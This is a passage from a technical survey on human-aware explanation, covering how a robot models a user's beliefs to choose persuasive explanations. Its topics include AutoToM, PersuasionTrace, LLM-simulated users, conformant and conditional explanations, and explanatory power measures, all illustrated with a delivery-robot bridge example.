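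Besides tailoring, the two programs differed in how often they answered all of the user's objections. The tailored program did so in 83 per cent of its dialogues and the random baseline in 65 per cent. Among those dialogues, the baseline's average change was larger, at 0.203 against 0.165. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that this model of beliefs and concerns made the program more persuasive. It also could not show whether beliefs or concerns mattered more, because the tailored program always used both.

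The program also makes limited use of what the user says. To simulate replies, it assumes that people prefer objections that they believe and that relate to their main concerns. It could use the same assumption to infer concerns from replies, as in inverse planning. For example, an objection about student debt would suggest that the user cares about student finances. Instead, it predicts the user's concerns from a personality questionnaire and does not update them during the conversation. The cycling study suggests that this ignores useful evidence, because people's choice of argument reflected their concerns.

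### Language models as a source of hypotheses

To use inverse planning, a designer has to list the possible beliefs and preferences and specify how likely each action is under every combination. Chandra and colleagues point out that each existing model covers a particular agent doing a particular task, and that a single network has a fixed number of parts. The network for the override cannot represent a user who chooses the bridge because they want to look at the river. Chandra and colleagues propose a small programming language with terms such as "knows" and "wants" to make it easier to write a new model for each situation.

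Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, let a language model do this work. It reads a description of a situation, proposes a few hypotheses about each hidden mental state, and estimates the probabilities that Bayes' rule needs. When a person sees only part of the world, for example, the inference about their current belief is

$$P(b_t \mid s_t, a_t) \propto \sum_{b_{t-1},\, o_t,\, g} P(a_t \mid b_t, g)\, P(b_t \mid b_{t-1}, o_t)\, P(o_t \mid s_t)\, P(b_{t-1})\, P(g)$$

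The right-hand side combines the probability of the action given the belief and goal, how a new observation $o_t$ changes an earlier belief, and the probability of that observation in the actual state of the world $s_t$. The sum runs over all variables that do not appear on the left-hand side.

AutoToM also selects which mental states to include. In one test story, a florist sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her noticing, and she starts arranging them into a bouquet. The initial network contains the state of the roses, what the florist observes and what she believes, and it gives a probability of 0.50 that she believes the roses are fresh. AutoToM then adds her action and her goal. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would not use roses she knew were damaged, so her action becomes evidence that she believes they are fresh.

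On five sets of test questions, AutoToM answered 80.9 per cent correctly on average. GPT-4o, the language model it relied on, scored 63.4 per cent alone. AutoToM's lead was largest on a set with very long descriptions (75.5 against 44.0 per cent) and small on a set of short everyday stories (86.9 against 82.4 per cent). GPT-4o is now several generations old, so the lead may be smaller with current models. The questions are also about fictional characters, for whom the test writers know the right answer.

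AutoToM's way of choosing a network is risky for an agent that has to understand a real user, because it rewards certainty rather than accuracy. It adds a mental state only if the gain in certainty exceeds a small penalty for complexity. In the bridge example, assuming that the user wants safety gives a probability of 0.89 that they believe the bridge is open, while allowing for both priorities gives 0.72. AutoToM's criterion favors the assumption because it is simpler and gives a more certain answer, but the extra certainty comes from ignoring the possibility that the user has the other priority. Zhang and colleagues also report that the language model can misjudge likelihoods when several hypotheses are similar, so it is least reliable when the user's possible motives are hardest to tell apart.

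*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, by Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), tried a related method with a physical robot. A person and a robot built a structure from nine coloured pieces. Each had a picture of how it should look from their own side but couldn't see the other's picture. The robot considered four pictures the person might have and initially gave each a probability of 0.25. For each one, a language model listed the moves that someone with that picture would plausibly make and compared them with the person's actual moves. The robot used the result as the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

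Five graduate students took part. They needed 5.2 steps on average with this robot and 6.4 with the same robot without the goal estimates. Their average trust scores were 84.9 and 81.1, respectively. On average, the probability of the correct picture rose after each of the two updates in a task. Mangalindan and colleagues call this a pilot, and with five people a difference of about one step could easily be due to chance.

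Their description of the update also suggests that it counts some evidence twice. At each update, the language model compares the person's whole history of moves with its predictions, and the robot multiplies the result by its previous estimate, which already reflects the earlier moves. If an early move is twice as likely under one picture of the person as under another, counting it at two updates turns odds of 2 to 1 into 4 to 1. It would be safer for the language model to compare only the new moves.

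The task avoids the identification problem because both partners can see all the pieces, so the robot has to infer only what the person wants. The robot on the bridge route also has to consider that the person may hold a mistaken belief.

### Delays as losses or gains

All these inferences depend on how people choose when they are unsure of the outcome. The simplest assumption is that the user picks the route with the lowest expected delay. Prospect theory instead combines the weighting curve for probabilities with a value function, which measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a gain of $x$ has a value of $x^{0.88}$ and a loss of $x$ has a value of $-2.25\,x^{0.88}$.

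Suppose the detour makes the delivery 10 minutes late for certain. The bridge route is on time if the bridge is open and 20 minutes late if it is closed, and the user thinks the two are equally likely. The expected delay is 10 minutes either way. If we apply the estimates to minutes instead of dollars, the user's choice depends on when they expected the parcel:

| What the user expected | Value of the detour | Value of the bridge | Choice |
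|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery on time, so delays are losses | -17.1 | -14.3 | Bridge |
| A 20-minute delay, so time saved is a gain | 7.6 | 5.9 | Detour |

Both users hold the same belief about the bridge and care only about time, but one overrides the robot and the other does not. People often gamble to avoid a certain loss but choose a certain gain over a gamble. The factor of 2.25 does not change the choice here because it affects both routes equally. It matters when one option could turn out better or worse than expected. For example, a user who expects the parcel at noon would turn down an equal chance of getting it ten minutes early or ten minutes late.

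A robot that ignores this can misread an override. With these estimates, the user who expected the parcel on time would choose the bridge if they thought a closure was less than about 64 per cent likely. A robot that assumes people minimise expected delay will infer from that choice that the user thinks a closure is less than 50 per cent likely. It may then present evidence of the closure to someone who already thinks the bridge is probably closed.

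The value function, like the weighting curve, comes from choices between gambles for money, so it may not describe people waiting for a parcel. A risk-sensitive model also has more parameters than one based on expected delay, so the designer should compare how well the two models predict new choices.

Even if the risk-sensitive model predicts better, it makes the identification problem harder, because an override can now come from a belief, a priority or a reference point. Asking the user when they expected the delivery would help the robot tell whether they see the detour as a loss.

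## Testing the human model against real changes of belief

By now the robot's model of its user may include beliefs, priorities, a reference point and two parameters for how the user rates arguments. A model with so many adjustable parts needs to be tested on how well it predicts what the user will say or do next.

### What to measure

One option is to use the user's ranking of several hypotheses, as in the Luminara Gardens studies, but a ranking doesn't measure how strongly the user believes each one.

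Calibration does take the strength of a belief into account. A human model is calibrated if, among the cases where it puts a user's belief at about 0.7, the users' reports average 0.7. But a calibrated model can still be useless. If half of users put the probability that the bridge is closed at 0.9 and the other half put it at 0.1, a robot that assumes 0.5 for everyone is perfectly calibrated but wrong by 0.4 about every user.

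Prediction errors can cancel out in real data too. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK to rate their agreement with statements on three topics, such as universal basic income. Participants gave their ratings on a five-point scale before and after reading three Reddit comments. Six language models then predicted each person's second rating from the first one, the comments and a description of the person. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest average signed error, only 0.01 points, because its errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Its mean absolute error, which ignores direction, was 0.82 points, the second worst of the six. A test should therefore report the mean absolute error.

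Predicting the user's next belief report is a stricter test, because the agent has to follow the conversation as it happens. People often don't change their minds, so the agent's error is informative only when compared with the error of a rule that uses the user's last report as its prediction.

For an agent that explains its plans, the most relevant measure is whether the explanations it chooses with the model work better than others. An accurate model makes no difference if the agent would have given the same explanation without it. A before-and-after test can't show this by itself. Hadoux and colleagues concluded that their tailored program was better than the random baseline, but they tested each group's change of opinion separately instead of comparing the two groups.

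### Why the final belief is a weak test

Many studies ask people about their beliefs only before and after a conversation. Suppose a user starts 40 per cent sure that the detour is best. When the robot says the bridge is closed, the user's confidence jumps to 75 per cent. It falls to 50 when the user remembers the reopening notice, then settles at 60 after the robot replies that the notice is out of date.

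| | After message 1 | After message 2 | After message 3 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's report | 75 | 50 | 60 | |
| Model that assumes steady progress | 47 | 53 | 60 | 10.3 |
| Model that follows the arguments | 70 | 55 | 66 | 5.3 |
| Last report repeated | 40 | 75 | 50 | 23.3 |

When the robot had to choose its second message, the steady model classified a fairly convinced user as undecided. The robot would have repeated its evidence for the closure when it should have been looking for objections. Comparing only final beliefs does not reveal this error, because the steady model predicts the final belief exactly and the better model is off by 6 points.

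### PersuasionTrace

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) built a web platform called PersuasionTrace to record these intermediate beliefs. They analysed 255 conversations, each with a different US participant. Participants first rated their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argued for the claim if the rating was 50 or lower, and against it otherwise. Participants gave a new rating after each of its messages and another at the end.

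To look for patterns, Moore and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort 84 conversations into two groups. All 84 were about the claim that social media are making people stupid. A shift of 1 would cover the whole scale.

| Group | People | Average shift towards GPT-5's side | Typical course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 44 | 0.039 | Stays close to the starting belief |
| Shifting | 40 | 0.437 | Moves a lot early, drifts partly back, then levels off |

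A before-and-after study would have recorded the overall shift but missed the early peak. An agent that stops explaining at that peak will overestimate how convinced the user remains.

The evidence for two distinct kinds of people is weaker. An algorithm set to find two groups will find two even if people differ only by degree, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the split largely reflects how much people moved overall. People who started with a higher belief were also more likely to be in the shifting group. Since GPT-5 argued against anyone above 50, a person who started at 95 had much more room to move than one who started at 55. Some of the drift back could also be noise, because a person who happens to give an extreme rating will usually give a more moderate one next.

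### A Bayesian network as the user model

Moore and colleagues also built a simulated user whose beliefs form a Bayesian network. For each of 27 claims, a language model proposed four related beliefs and the links between them. For the claim about social media, one of these beliefs was that algorithmic feeds shorten attention spans. A second language model estimated how likely a random American adult would be to hold each combination of beliefs, and these estimates set the strength of the links. A clean-up step then removed unclear links and any beliefs left unconnected to the claim.

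This user model is again a distribution over possible worlds, with 32 worlds covering the claim and four related beliefs. Unlike the uniform distribution that Tang and colleagues start from, it contains connections between beliefs from the beginning, but those connections come from language models rather than from the people whose beliefs they describe.

The simulated user processes each message in three stages:

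1. A language model splits the message into at most five separate claims. It scores how strongly each one supports the persuader's side ($p$, from 0 to 1), how relevant it is to each belief ($r$, also from 0 to 1), and how much it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
2. The program turns these scores into likelihood ratios and uses them to update the network.
3. A language model writes the user's reply, based on the updated beliefs.

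For a given belief, the likelihood ratio is

$$LR = \begin{cases} 1 + f u & \text{if } u > 0 \\ \dfrac{1}{1 + f\,|u|} & \text{if } u < 0 \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } f = \frac{\phi\, r}{3}, \quad u = 2(p - 0.5)$$

If $u$ is 0, the ratio is 1 and the belief does not change. $\phi$ is the claim's rhetorical force for this user, since each simulated user is sensitive to logic, emotion or authority. With $\phi = 1$, $r = 0.9$ and $p = 0.9$, the ratio is 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.24, which raises a belief from 0.50 to 0.55. Five such claims about the same belief would raise it from 0.50 to 0.75.

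This is a form of virtual evidence, so the order of the claims doesn't matter and a repeated claim counts again. The network also cannot reproduce the drift back in the shifting group well, because it updates only on the persuader's messages. Its belief in the claim moves back only when the language model scores part of a message as working against the persuader's side, whereas a person may drift back because they thought of an objection themselves.

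### How well the network imitated people

Moore and colleagues compared the network with two simpler simulated users. One was a language model simply told to reply as the participant. The other had the network's beliefs listed in its prompt but no rule for updating them.

| Test | Network | Plain language model | Language model with beliefs listed | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, 0 to 100 | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
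| Replay error (lower is better) | 0.1429 | 0.1454 | 0.1450 | 0.1507 |
| Difference between arguing for and against (lower is better) | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.236 | – |
| Extra movement when the persuader only repeats the claim (lower is better) | -0.069 | 0.076 | 0.098 | – |

A language model, GPT-5.4, assigned the human-likeness scores. It read each conversation together with the belief reports and scored how human the persuaded party seemed. Its instructions covered the style of the messages as well as the changes of belief. The prompt for the network's replies included a detailed style guide with suggested phrases for expressing doubt, while the plain language model had no such guide. Some of the gap of almost 17 points may therefore come from better writing. The sample is also unclear, because Moore and colleagues report 50 scored conversations of each kind but list only 32 in the human group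 they drew from.

The replay test compares the simulations with what people reported. Each simulated user started with one participant's beliefs about social media and went through a new conversation. The error combines the differences in the final belief in the claim, the final related beliefs, and how much the related beliefs changed. The network had the lowest error, but its lead over the plain language model was only 0.0025, or a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale. Moore and colleagues treat this as a pilot result. The error leaves out the reports between messages, so the test doesn't show whether the network follows the course of a conversation better.

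All three simulations had a lower error than the human reference, which used other participants with similar starting beliefs. A simulation can do this without being more humanlike than a person, because one person's answer is a noisy prediction of another's, and a guess near the average avoids much of that noise. If the reference compares single people with each other and their answers are normally distributed, guessing the group average instead would reduce the error by about 29 per cent, to 0.107. None of the simulations came close to that, so the average of similar people could be a better predictor than any of them.

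The last two rows of the table show failures that an overall score can hide. The language model with the listed beliefs started almost certain that felons should not regain the vote, and GPT-5 moved it from 0.01 to 0.93. When it started at 0.99 and GPT-5 argued the opposite side, it did not move at all. The plain language model barely moved in response to GPT-5's arguments against internet censorship, but went from 0.03 to 0.92 when a program just repeated that the claim was false. The network resists such repetition partly because its instructions don't count bare assertions as logic.

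These failures also affect conclusions about persuaders. Moore and colleagues ranked five language models and the program that only repeats the claim. That program came first or second with the two simpler simulated users and last with the network.

### What the two groups mean for fixed parameters

A shifting group is consistent with Persona's fixed $s$ and $r$, because these describe how someone uses a rating scale, not how easily they change their mind.

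A fixed parameter for persuadability is harder to defend. Suppose a user's belief in the detour rises from 20 to 50 after the robot's first message. With a fixed parameter, the robot infers that each message closes 37.5 per cent of the distance to 100, and predicts 69, 80 and 88 for the next three reports. If the user behaves like the shifting group and reports 65, 60 and 58, the last prediction is 30 points too high. Using the user's previous report as the prediction would have been off by 2.

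The robot could instead estimate which group the user resembles and expect large movements only at the start. The study's proportions give the shifting group a starting probability of 40/84, or 0.48. If 70 per cent of this group and 10 per cent of the steady group moved by at least 15 points after the first message, such a move would raise the probability to 0.86, and its absence would lower it to 0.23. A designer would have to replace these assumed percentages with data.

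Each participant had only one conversation, so nobody knows whether the same person would be in the same group on another topic. Someone who never changes their mind about social media may be easy to convince about a road closure. Until a study follows people across several topics, the robot should estimate a person's persuadability separately for each topic.

### When simulated users can replace people

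Testing with people is slow and expensive, so designers may want to use language models as test users. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested how well this works, using posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. Posters mark replies that succeed. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, one marked and one unmarked, and asked eight language models to take the poster's role and decide whether each reply had changed their view.

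The models were wrong in 41 to 46 per cent of cases, while guessing would be wrong in 50 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The correct share of replies to accept was 50 per cent, but GLM-4.7 accepted about 33 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite about 80 per cent. The same Gemini model accepted only about 20 per cent when asked to judge as an outside observer, so a designer could make test users stubborn or gullible just by rewording the prompt.

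Using several models wouldn't solve the problem, because they agreed with one another more than with the human authors. They also shared some preferences that people didn't have. Replies that introduced new content were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade the models.

In the forum data, the label for the first reply is misleading if the author changed their mind later in the discussion. The models also had no information about the authors beyond their posts, and even a human stranger might find it hard to guess what would convince an author. The low agreement therefore doesn't show how well a model would do with more information about a person.

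Pohl and colleagues gave the models more information, and the person's actual starting belief was the useful part. With it, five of the six models showed no significant bias in one direction. When the models had to infer the starting belief from demographic and personality data, all six failed to reproduce the later beliefs. Even with the correct starting belief, the models changed their ratings more often than people did and in smaller steps, and their rankings of the most convincing comments were almost unrelated to the participants' rankings. In a longer dialogue, each simulated answer becomes the starting point for the next, so these errors can accumulate.

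A simulated study can also find effects that do not exist. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses a comparison in which language models produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant with people. A designer who tests tailored explanations on simulated users might therefore see a benefit that real users would not get. Hullman and colleagues accept simulations for exploratory work, such as finding flaws in a study's design, but for firm conclusions they recommend collecting some human data and using it to correct the simulated results statistically. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) sets a similar condition and limits the method to averages, whereas a human model has to get individual beliefs right.

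Simulated users are thus suitable for finding software errors and rehearsing a study. A designer can also use them to test whether a fitting method works in principle, by programming users with known values of $s$ and $r$ and checking whether Persona recovers them. This test doesn't require the users to resemble people. But simulated users cannot show that one human model describes real people better than another, because the result may depend on which simulation the designer chose.

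### A test procedure

A designer could test the delivery robot's human model as follows.

1. **Fix the measure in advance.** Use the mean absolute error in predicting the user's next report. Choose a few statements to ask about, such as whether the bridge is closed, whether the notice is current and whether the detour is best.
2. **Collect reports throughout.** Ask for beliefs from 0 to 100 before the dialogue, after every message and at the end. Moore and colleagues warn that repeated questions may themselves stabilise people's answers, so ask a random third of the participants only at the start and the end. If their final beliefs differ from those of the others, the questions had an effect.
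3. **Add a control dialogue.** Randomly assign some participants to discuss an unrelated topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats, while they rate the same statements about the route. If the robot always argues against the user's first answer, chance alone can look like persuasion. For example, a user who usually answers 60 but starts with 70 will seem to have moved 10 points towards the robot's side. The control group shows how large this effect is. Moore and colleagues had such a group, but with only nine people.
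4. **Hold out people and rounds.** Use half of the participants to choose any settings that apply to everyone, and test on the other half. For each person in the test half, fit the personal parameters to the first two rounds and record each later prediction before the user answers.
5. **Compare with simple baselines.** These should include the user's last report, the average report of people with a similar starting belief, and the same update without personal parameters. If the robot's average error is 6 points and the best baseline's is 8, the model has removed a quarter of the error.
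6. **Find the chance level.** Match each person's predictions with the reports of a randomly chosen other person, and repeat this 1,000 times. If the correct matching doesn't have a lower error than at least 95 per cent of the random ones, there is little evidence that the robot has learned anything about individuals.
7. **Measure the users' own consistency.** Ask one question twice with no new argument in between. If people's answers differ by 5 points on average, an error of 6 is about as good as the designer can expect. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that used this yardstick with a gap of two weeks, and found simulations of individuals 85 per cent as accurate as the people themselves.
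8. **Test the explanations.** In a new set of dialogues, give half of the users explanations that the robot chose with their own model, and the other half explanations that it chose with another participant's model. Compare the two groups directly, using questions about why the robot took the detour. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 50 to 60 per cent, the designer needs about 390 people in each group.

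## Choosing an explanation when the user's model is uncertain

After the user rates A1 and replies with A2, the robot estimates a probability of 0.088 that the user thinks the detour is best. To decide what to say next, the robot can assume that the user will accept a message and condition the distribution on that message. To keep the model to three statements, we now use $o$ to mean that a reopening notice is still in force, so telling the user that the notice does not apply makes $o$ false.

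| Message | Probability of the message before the robot sends it | Probability of $d$ if the user accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is closed | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| The reopening notice does not apply | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| Both | 0.04 | 0.86 |

Repeating that the bridge is closed achieves little because it does not rule out $w_2$. In that world, which has probability 0.45, the bridge is closed but the user still rejects the detour because of the notice. The robot should answer the objection about the notice instead.

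The user may not accept this message, since it contradicts something they almost certainly believe, so the robot will probably need evidence, such as the date on the notice. But as long as the user has more than an 8 per cent chance of accepting the message about the notice, it will raise $d$ more on average than the message about the closure, even if the user is sure to accept the closure.

The choice of message also stays the same if the arguments come in a different order, although the estimate changes. If A2 had come before A1, $d$ would be 0.68. The message about the closure would then raise it to 0.81, and the one about the notice would raise it to 0.97.

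The user's rating of A1 still matters, even though A2 seemed to override it. For the user whose rating gave A1 a probability of only 0.2, the message about the notice would raise $d$ from 0.064 to 0.47, and adding the closure would not help. This user doubted A1 before the notice came up, so the robot also has to explain why a closure makes this detour the best route.

The 0.14 figure depends on the uniform starting distribution, in which the notice and the closure are unrelated. If the user takes the notice as proof that the bridge is open, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are ruled out. Explaining the closure alone would then raise $d$ to 0.86, because the user could not accept the closure without giving up their belief in the notice. The robot can check whether the user reasons this way by asking if the bridge might be closed despite the notice.

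### One explanation for every candidate

Where the robot has a list of candidate human models, it can look for an explanation that works for all of them. In their 2018 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues call this a conformant explanation. They measure how close an explanation comes to this standard by its robustness, which is the total probability of the candidates for which it works:

$$R(\mathcal{E}) = \sum_{M \,:\, C(\pi^*,\, M + \mathcal{E}) \,=\, C^*_{M + \mathcal{E}}} P(M)$$

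Here $M + \mathcal{E}$ is the candidate model after the user has taken in the explanation. A conformant explanation has a robustness of 1.

In the Fetch example, the user knows each fact with the same probability as before: 0.8 for the need to tuck the arm, 0.5 for the need to lower the torso, and 0.2 for the effect of tucking on the torso. If all actions cost the same, the possible explanations compare as follows.

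| What Fetch says | Robustness |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 |
| Moving requires a lowered torso | 0.2 |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | 0.6 |
| Tucking lowers the torso | 0.9 |
| Moving requires a tucked arm, and tucking lowers the torso | 1.0 |

Telling users only that moving requires a lowered torso is worse than telling them nothing, even though the statement is true. Most users do not know that tucking lowers the torso, so they would then think that the plan lacks a crouch. The best single fact to tell users is the one that the fewest of them know.

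Sreedharan and colleagues search for a conformant explanation by applying each change to both the most permissive and the strictest model. They try shorter explanations first and stop when the plan is optimal in the permissive model and workable in the strict one. In the Fetch example, telling the user that moving requires a tucked arm is enough in the permissive model, but in the strict one the torso is still too high. If the user is also told that tucking the arm lowers the torso, the plan passes both tests.

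The search always succeeds eventually, because the robot can describe every difference between the models if necessary. If a robustness of 0.9 is enough, the robot has to check the candidate models one by one. The same search can produce one explanation for a whole team, with each member's model as a candidate.

Conformant explanations often contain things the user already knows. Half of Fetch's users need no explanation, and 84 per cent already know at least one of the two facts. In the search-and-rescue example, the commander already knows one of the three messages in the conformant explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that such redundancy can annoy people and reduce their trust. Their simplest remedy is to penalize messages about uncertain points, so that the search prefers facts the user definitely lacks. This works only if those facts are enough to explain the plan.

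### Explanations that include a question

The robot can also ask what the user knows, then explain only what the user still needs to know. Sreedharan and colleagues call this a conditional explanation, a rule for choosing the robot's next message or question at each stage. In the rescue example, the robot asks whether the commander knows that a certain path has collapsed. She says yes, which leaves only candidate models of her in which the plan is already optimal, so the robot doesn't need to explain anything.

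The program finds such a rule by searching a tree. The robot chooses what to say, but the user determines the reply, so every question needs a continuation for both answers. A standard search, called AO*, would add up the costs of the two continuations. Sreedharan and colleagues discount the more expensive one:

$$\text{cost} = \min(h_1, h_2) + \gamma \max(h_1, h_2)$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the estimated costs after each answer, and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. (This is a different $\gamma$ from the one in the weighting curve.) Suppose that a question costs as much as one message, that one answer ends the explanation, and that the other requires all three messages. With $\gamma = 1$, asking costs 1 + 0 + 3 = 4, so the robot sends the three messages without asking. With $\gamma = 0.5$, asking costs 2.5 and the robot asks.

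This discount does not depend on how likely each answer is. If only 5 per cent of users would give the answer that ends the explanation, asking would cost an average of 1 + 0.95 × 3 = 3.85, compared with 3 for explaining immediately, so the robot should just explain. With these costs, asking is worthwhile only when the probability of that answer is above one third. A robot with a probabilistic human model can estimate this probability and should use it instead of a fixed discount.

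Searching the whole tree can take a long time, so Sreedharan and colleagues also describe a faster method in which the system guesses the user's answers during the search. Once the system finds an explanation, it asks the user to confirm the guesses. If some are wrong, it uses the user's answers to narrow the search and continues.

### Explanatory gain and explanatory power

Vasileiou and colleagues represent the user by a belief base and the agent by an ordinary knowledge base. An explanation no longer has to prove the agent's decision to the user, only to make it more probable. They measure the improvement by explanatory gain, an idea they take from the statistician I. J. Good. For an explanation $\epsilon$ of a statement $\varphi$, the gain is

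$$G(\epsilon, \varphi) = \log_2 \frac{P(\varphi \mid \epsilon)}{P(\varphi)}$$

A gain of 1 means that the explanation doubles the probability of $\varphi$. The gain is as high as possible whenever the explanation logically entails $\varphi$, however implausible the explanation is. Vasileiou and colleagues therefore define explanatory power, which also rewards plausibility:

$$EP(\epsilon, \varphi) = G(\epsilon, \varphi) + \gamma\, P(\epsilon)$$

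In one example, two explanations prove the same statement, and each has a gain of 0.25. Their probabilities are 0.68 and 0.80. With $\gamma = 0.5$, their explanatory power is 0.59 and 0.65, so the agent prefers the more plausible one.

In the bridge example, the same measure selects a poor message, a full restatement of A1, which the user has already heard and objected to. Restating A1 has a gain of 3.51 and a power of 3.55, since anyone who accepts both of its premises must accept the detour. The message about the notice has a gain of 3.15 and a power of 3.18. The plausibility term can't prevent this choice, because it never exceeds $\gamma$, while the gain has no upper limit. In Good's own measure, plausibility enters as a logarithm, which penalises very improbable explanations much more heavily, but with $\gamma = 0.5$ it would still select A1 here. The agent also needs the dialogue trace,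 so that it doesn't repeat an argument without answering the user's objection.

For model reconciliation, an explanation has two parts: $\epsilon^+$, which the user should accept, and $\epsilon^-$, which the user should reject. The gain has a second term for how much rejecting $\epsilon^-$ helps the user accept $\epsilon^+$:

$$G = \log_2 \frac{P(\varphi \mid \epsilon^+)}{P(\varphi)} + \log_2 \frac{P(\epsilon^+ \mid \neg\epsilon^-)}{P(\epsilon^+)}$$

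The explanatory power adds $\gamma\,(P(\epsilon^+) + P(\epsilon^-))$ to this. Vasileiou and colleagues set out to reduce conflict between the explanation and the user's beliefs, but the formula has no separate penalty for that conflict. This matters in the bridge example, where the robot wants the user to accept A1 and can ask them to reject either the notice or the inference from it.

| What the user should reject | Probability of A1 afterwards | Gain | Power with $\gamma = 0.5$ |
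|---|---|---|---|
| There is a notice in force ($o$) | 0.67 | 6.67 | 7.18 |
| If there is such a notice, the detour is not best ($o \to \neg d$) | 0.86 | 7.02 | 7.54 |

The measure favors attacking the inference. However, in propositional logic, rejecting $o \to \neg d$ means accepting both $o$ and $d$, so the user would have to accept that the detour is best in order to accept the explanation for it. Vasileiou and colleagues exclude explanations of the form "$d$ because $d$" as uninformative, but the statement the user is asked to reject can make an explanation circular in the same way.

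The formula also gives a higher score for rejecting a belief the user holds more firmly, because $P(\epsilon^-)$ has a positive sign. The second term rewards the rise in the probability of $\epsilon^+$ rather than its final value. If rejecting a belief raises that probability from 0.05 to 0.5, the term is 3.3, but if it raises it from 0.4 to 0.8, the term is only 1, even though the user in the second case would be more likely to accept the explanation. A designer who wants to avoid conflict should subtract a penalty for each firmly held belief the user would have to give up.

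### Finding the formulas

A knowledge base with thousands of formulas has too many possible explanations to compare them all. The algorithms of Vasileiou and colleagues rely on the fact that a knowledge base entails $\varphi$ exactly when adding $\neg\varphi$ makes it inconsistent. Two kinds of set describe the inconsistency. A minimal unsatisfiable set is a group of formulas that cannot all be true together, although removing any one of them makes the rest consistent. A minimal correction set is a group of formulas whose removal makes the remaining formulas consistent, when removing only part of the group would not.

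Every minimal unsatisfiable set contains at least one formula from each correction set. The program uses this to build an explanation:

1. Choose the smallest set of formulas that includes something from every correction set found so far.
2. Check whether these formulas entail $\varphi$. If they do, return them.
3. If not, find a new correction set that contains none of the chosen formulas, and repeat.

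Suppose the robot's knowledge base contains $c$, $c \to d$ and an irrelevant statement about the weather. The program adds $\neg d$ and starts with the empty set of formulas, which does not entail $d$. It finds the correction set $\{c\}$ and chooses $c$, which does not entail $d$ either. The next correction set is $\{c \to d\}$, so the program chooses both formulas. Together they entail $d$, and the search ends without trying the weather statement.

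To reconcile two knowledge bases, the program first removes a minimal set of the user's formulas that conflict with the agent's. It then looks for the formulas to add, and finally determines which of the removals were necessary.

The probabilistic version first narrows the search to the agent's formulas that hold in all of the $k$ most probable worlds where $\varphi$ is true. If these formulas entail $\varphi$, the program chooses the explanation from them. Otherwise, it reduces $k$ by one and tries again. The explanation's probability is at least the total probability of the $k$ worlds used. In the bridge example, the two most probable worlds where the detour is best are $w_1$ and $w_3$, and both premises of A1 hold in each. The program therefore returns A1, whose probability is guaranteed to be at least 0.075.

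The explanation meets a guaranteed minimum but may not be the best one available. The program also leaves out the weights on the user's formulas in the final reconciliation step. Its explanation may therefore require the user to reject a belief they are sure of when rejecting one they hold less strongly would have been enough.

Vasileiou and colleagues tested the algorithms on planning problems, scheduling problems and randomly generated logic problems, with a limit of 500 seconds each. They created the "human" models by removing some formulas from the agent's knowledge base and shortening others. In the mildest case, they removed 10 per cent of the formulas and shortened another 10 per cent; in the most severe case, both figures were 50 per cent. They chose the weights at random. The table gives the number of problems solved and the average running time, using $k = 200$ for the probabilistic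 version.

| Problems | Damage | Deterministic version | Probabilistic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 10% | 25 of 37, 67.0 s | 28 of 37, 59.7 s |
| Planning | 50% | 22 of 37, 84.3 s | 24 of 37, 89.9 s |
| Scheduling | 10% | 33 of 35, 51.4 s | 33 of 35, 33.1 s |
| Scheduling | 50% | 30 of 34, 34.4 s | 30 of 34, 21.5 s |
| Random logic | 10% | 27 of 32, 30.4 s | 21 of 32, 12.3 s |
| Random logic | 50% | 24 of 32, 3.8 s | 20 of 31, 0.5 s |

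The probabilistic version was usually no slower, because it searched fewer formulas. On the random problems it failed more often, mainly because finding the most probable worlds took too long. A delay of half a minute or more is acceptable for explaining a schedule overnight but not in conversation. Because the weights were random, the experiment measured computing time but not whether the explanations suit anyone.

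### Learning from earlier users' reactions

If the robot has no explicit human model, it can learn from the reactions of earlier users. Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, train a labelling model, which predicts whether a person will find a step of the robot's behaviour understandable after hearing a given set of messages. The robot then chooses the set of messages $m$ that minimises

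$$C(m) + \alpha \sum_{i} \bigl(1 - L(\text{step}_i, m)\bigr)$$

$C(m)$ is the total penalty for sending the messages, $L$ is 1 for a step that the model predicts the user will understand and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is the penalty for leaving a step unexplained. If $\alpha$ is 2 and the penalty for a message is 1, the robot should send a message even if it explains only one puzzling step.

They tested this with 45 people recruited online, who watched a simulated warehouse robot carry a fragile box and make a detour to an inspection station. Participants saw eight runs, received explanatory messages in random order, and marked the steps that puzzled them. The researchers excluded seven people who found nothing puzzling in the first run, which came before any explanation. They trained a decision tree on the other 38 people's answers, and it reached an average score of 0.935 on data left out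 of its training.

The tree predicted that one message would be enough to explain the detour, namely that fragile boxes need inspection at that station. People could work out from this that the box must be fragile. The smallest complete explanation would have included that fact too, since model reconciliation assumes that users change only what the robot tells them to change. A labelling model can learn to leave out such facts without representing how people infer them.

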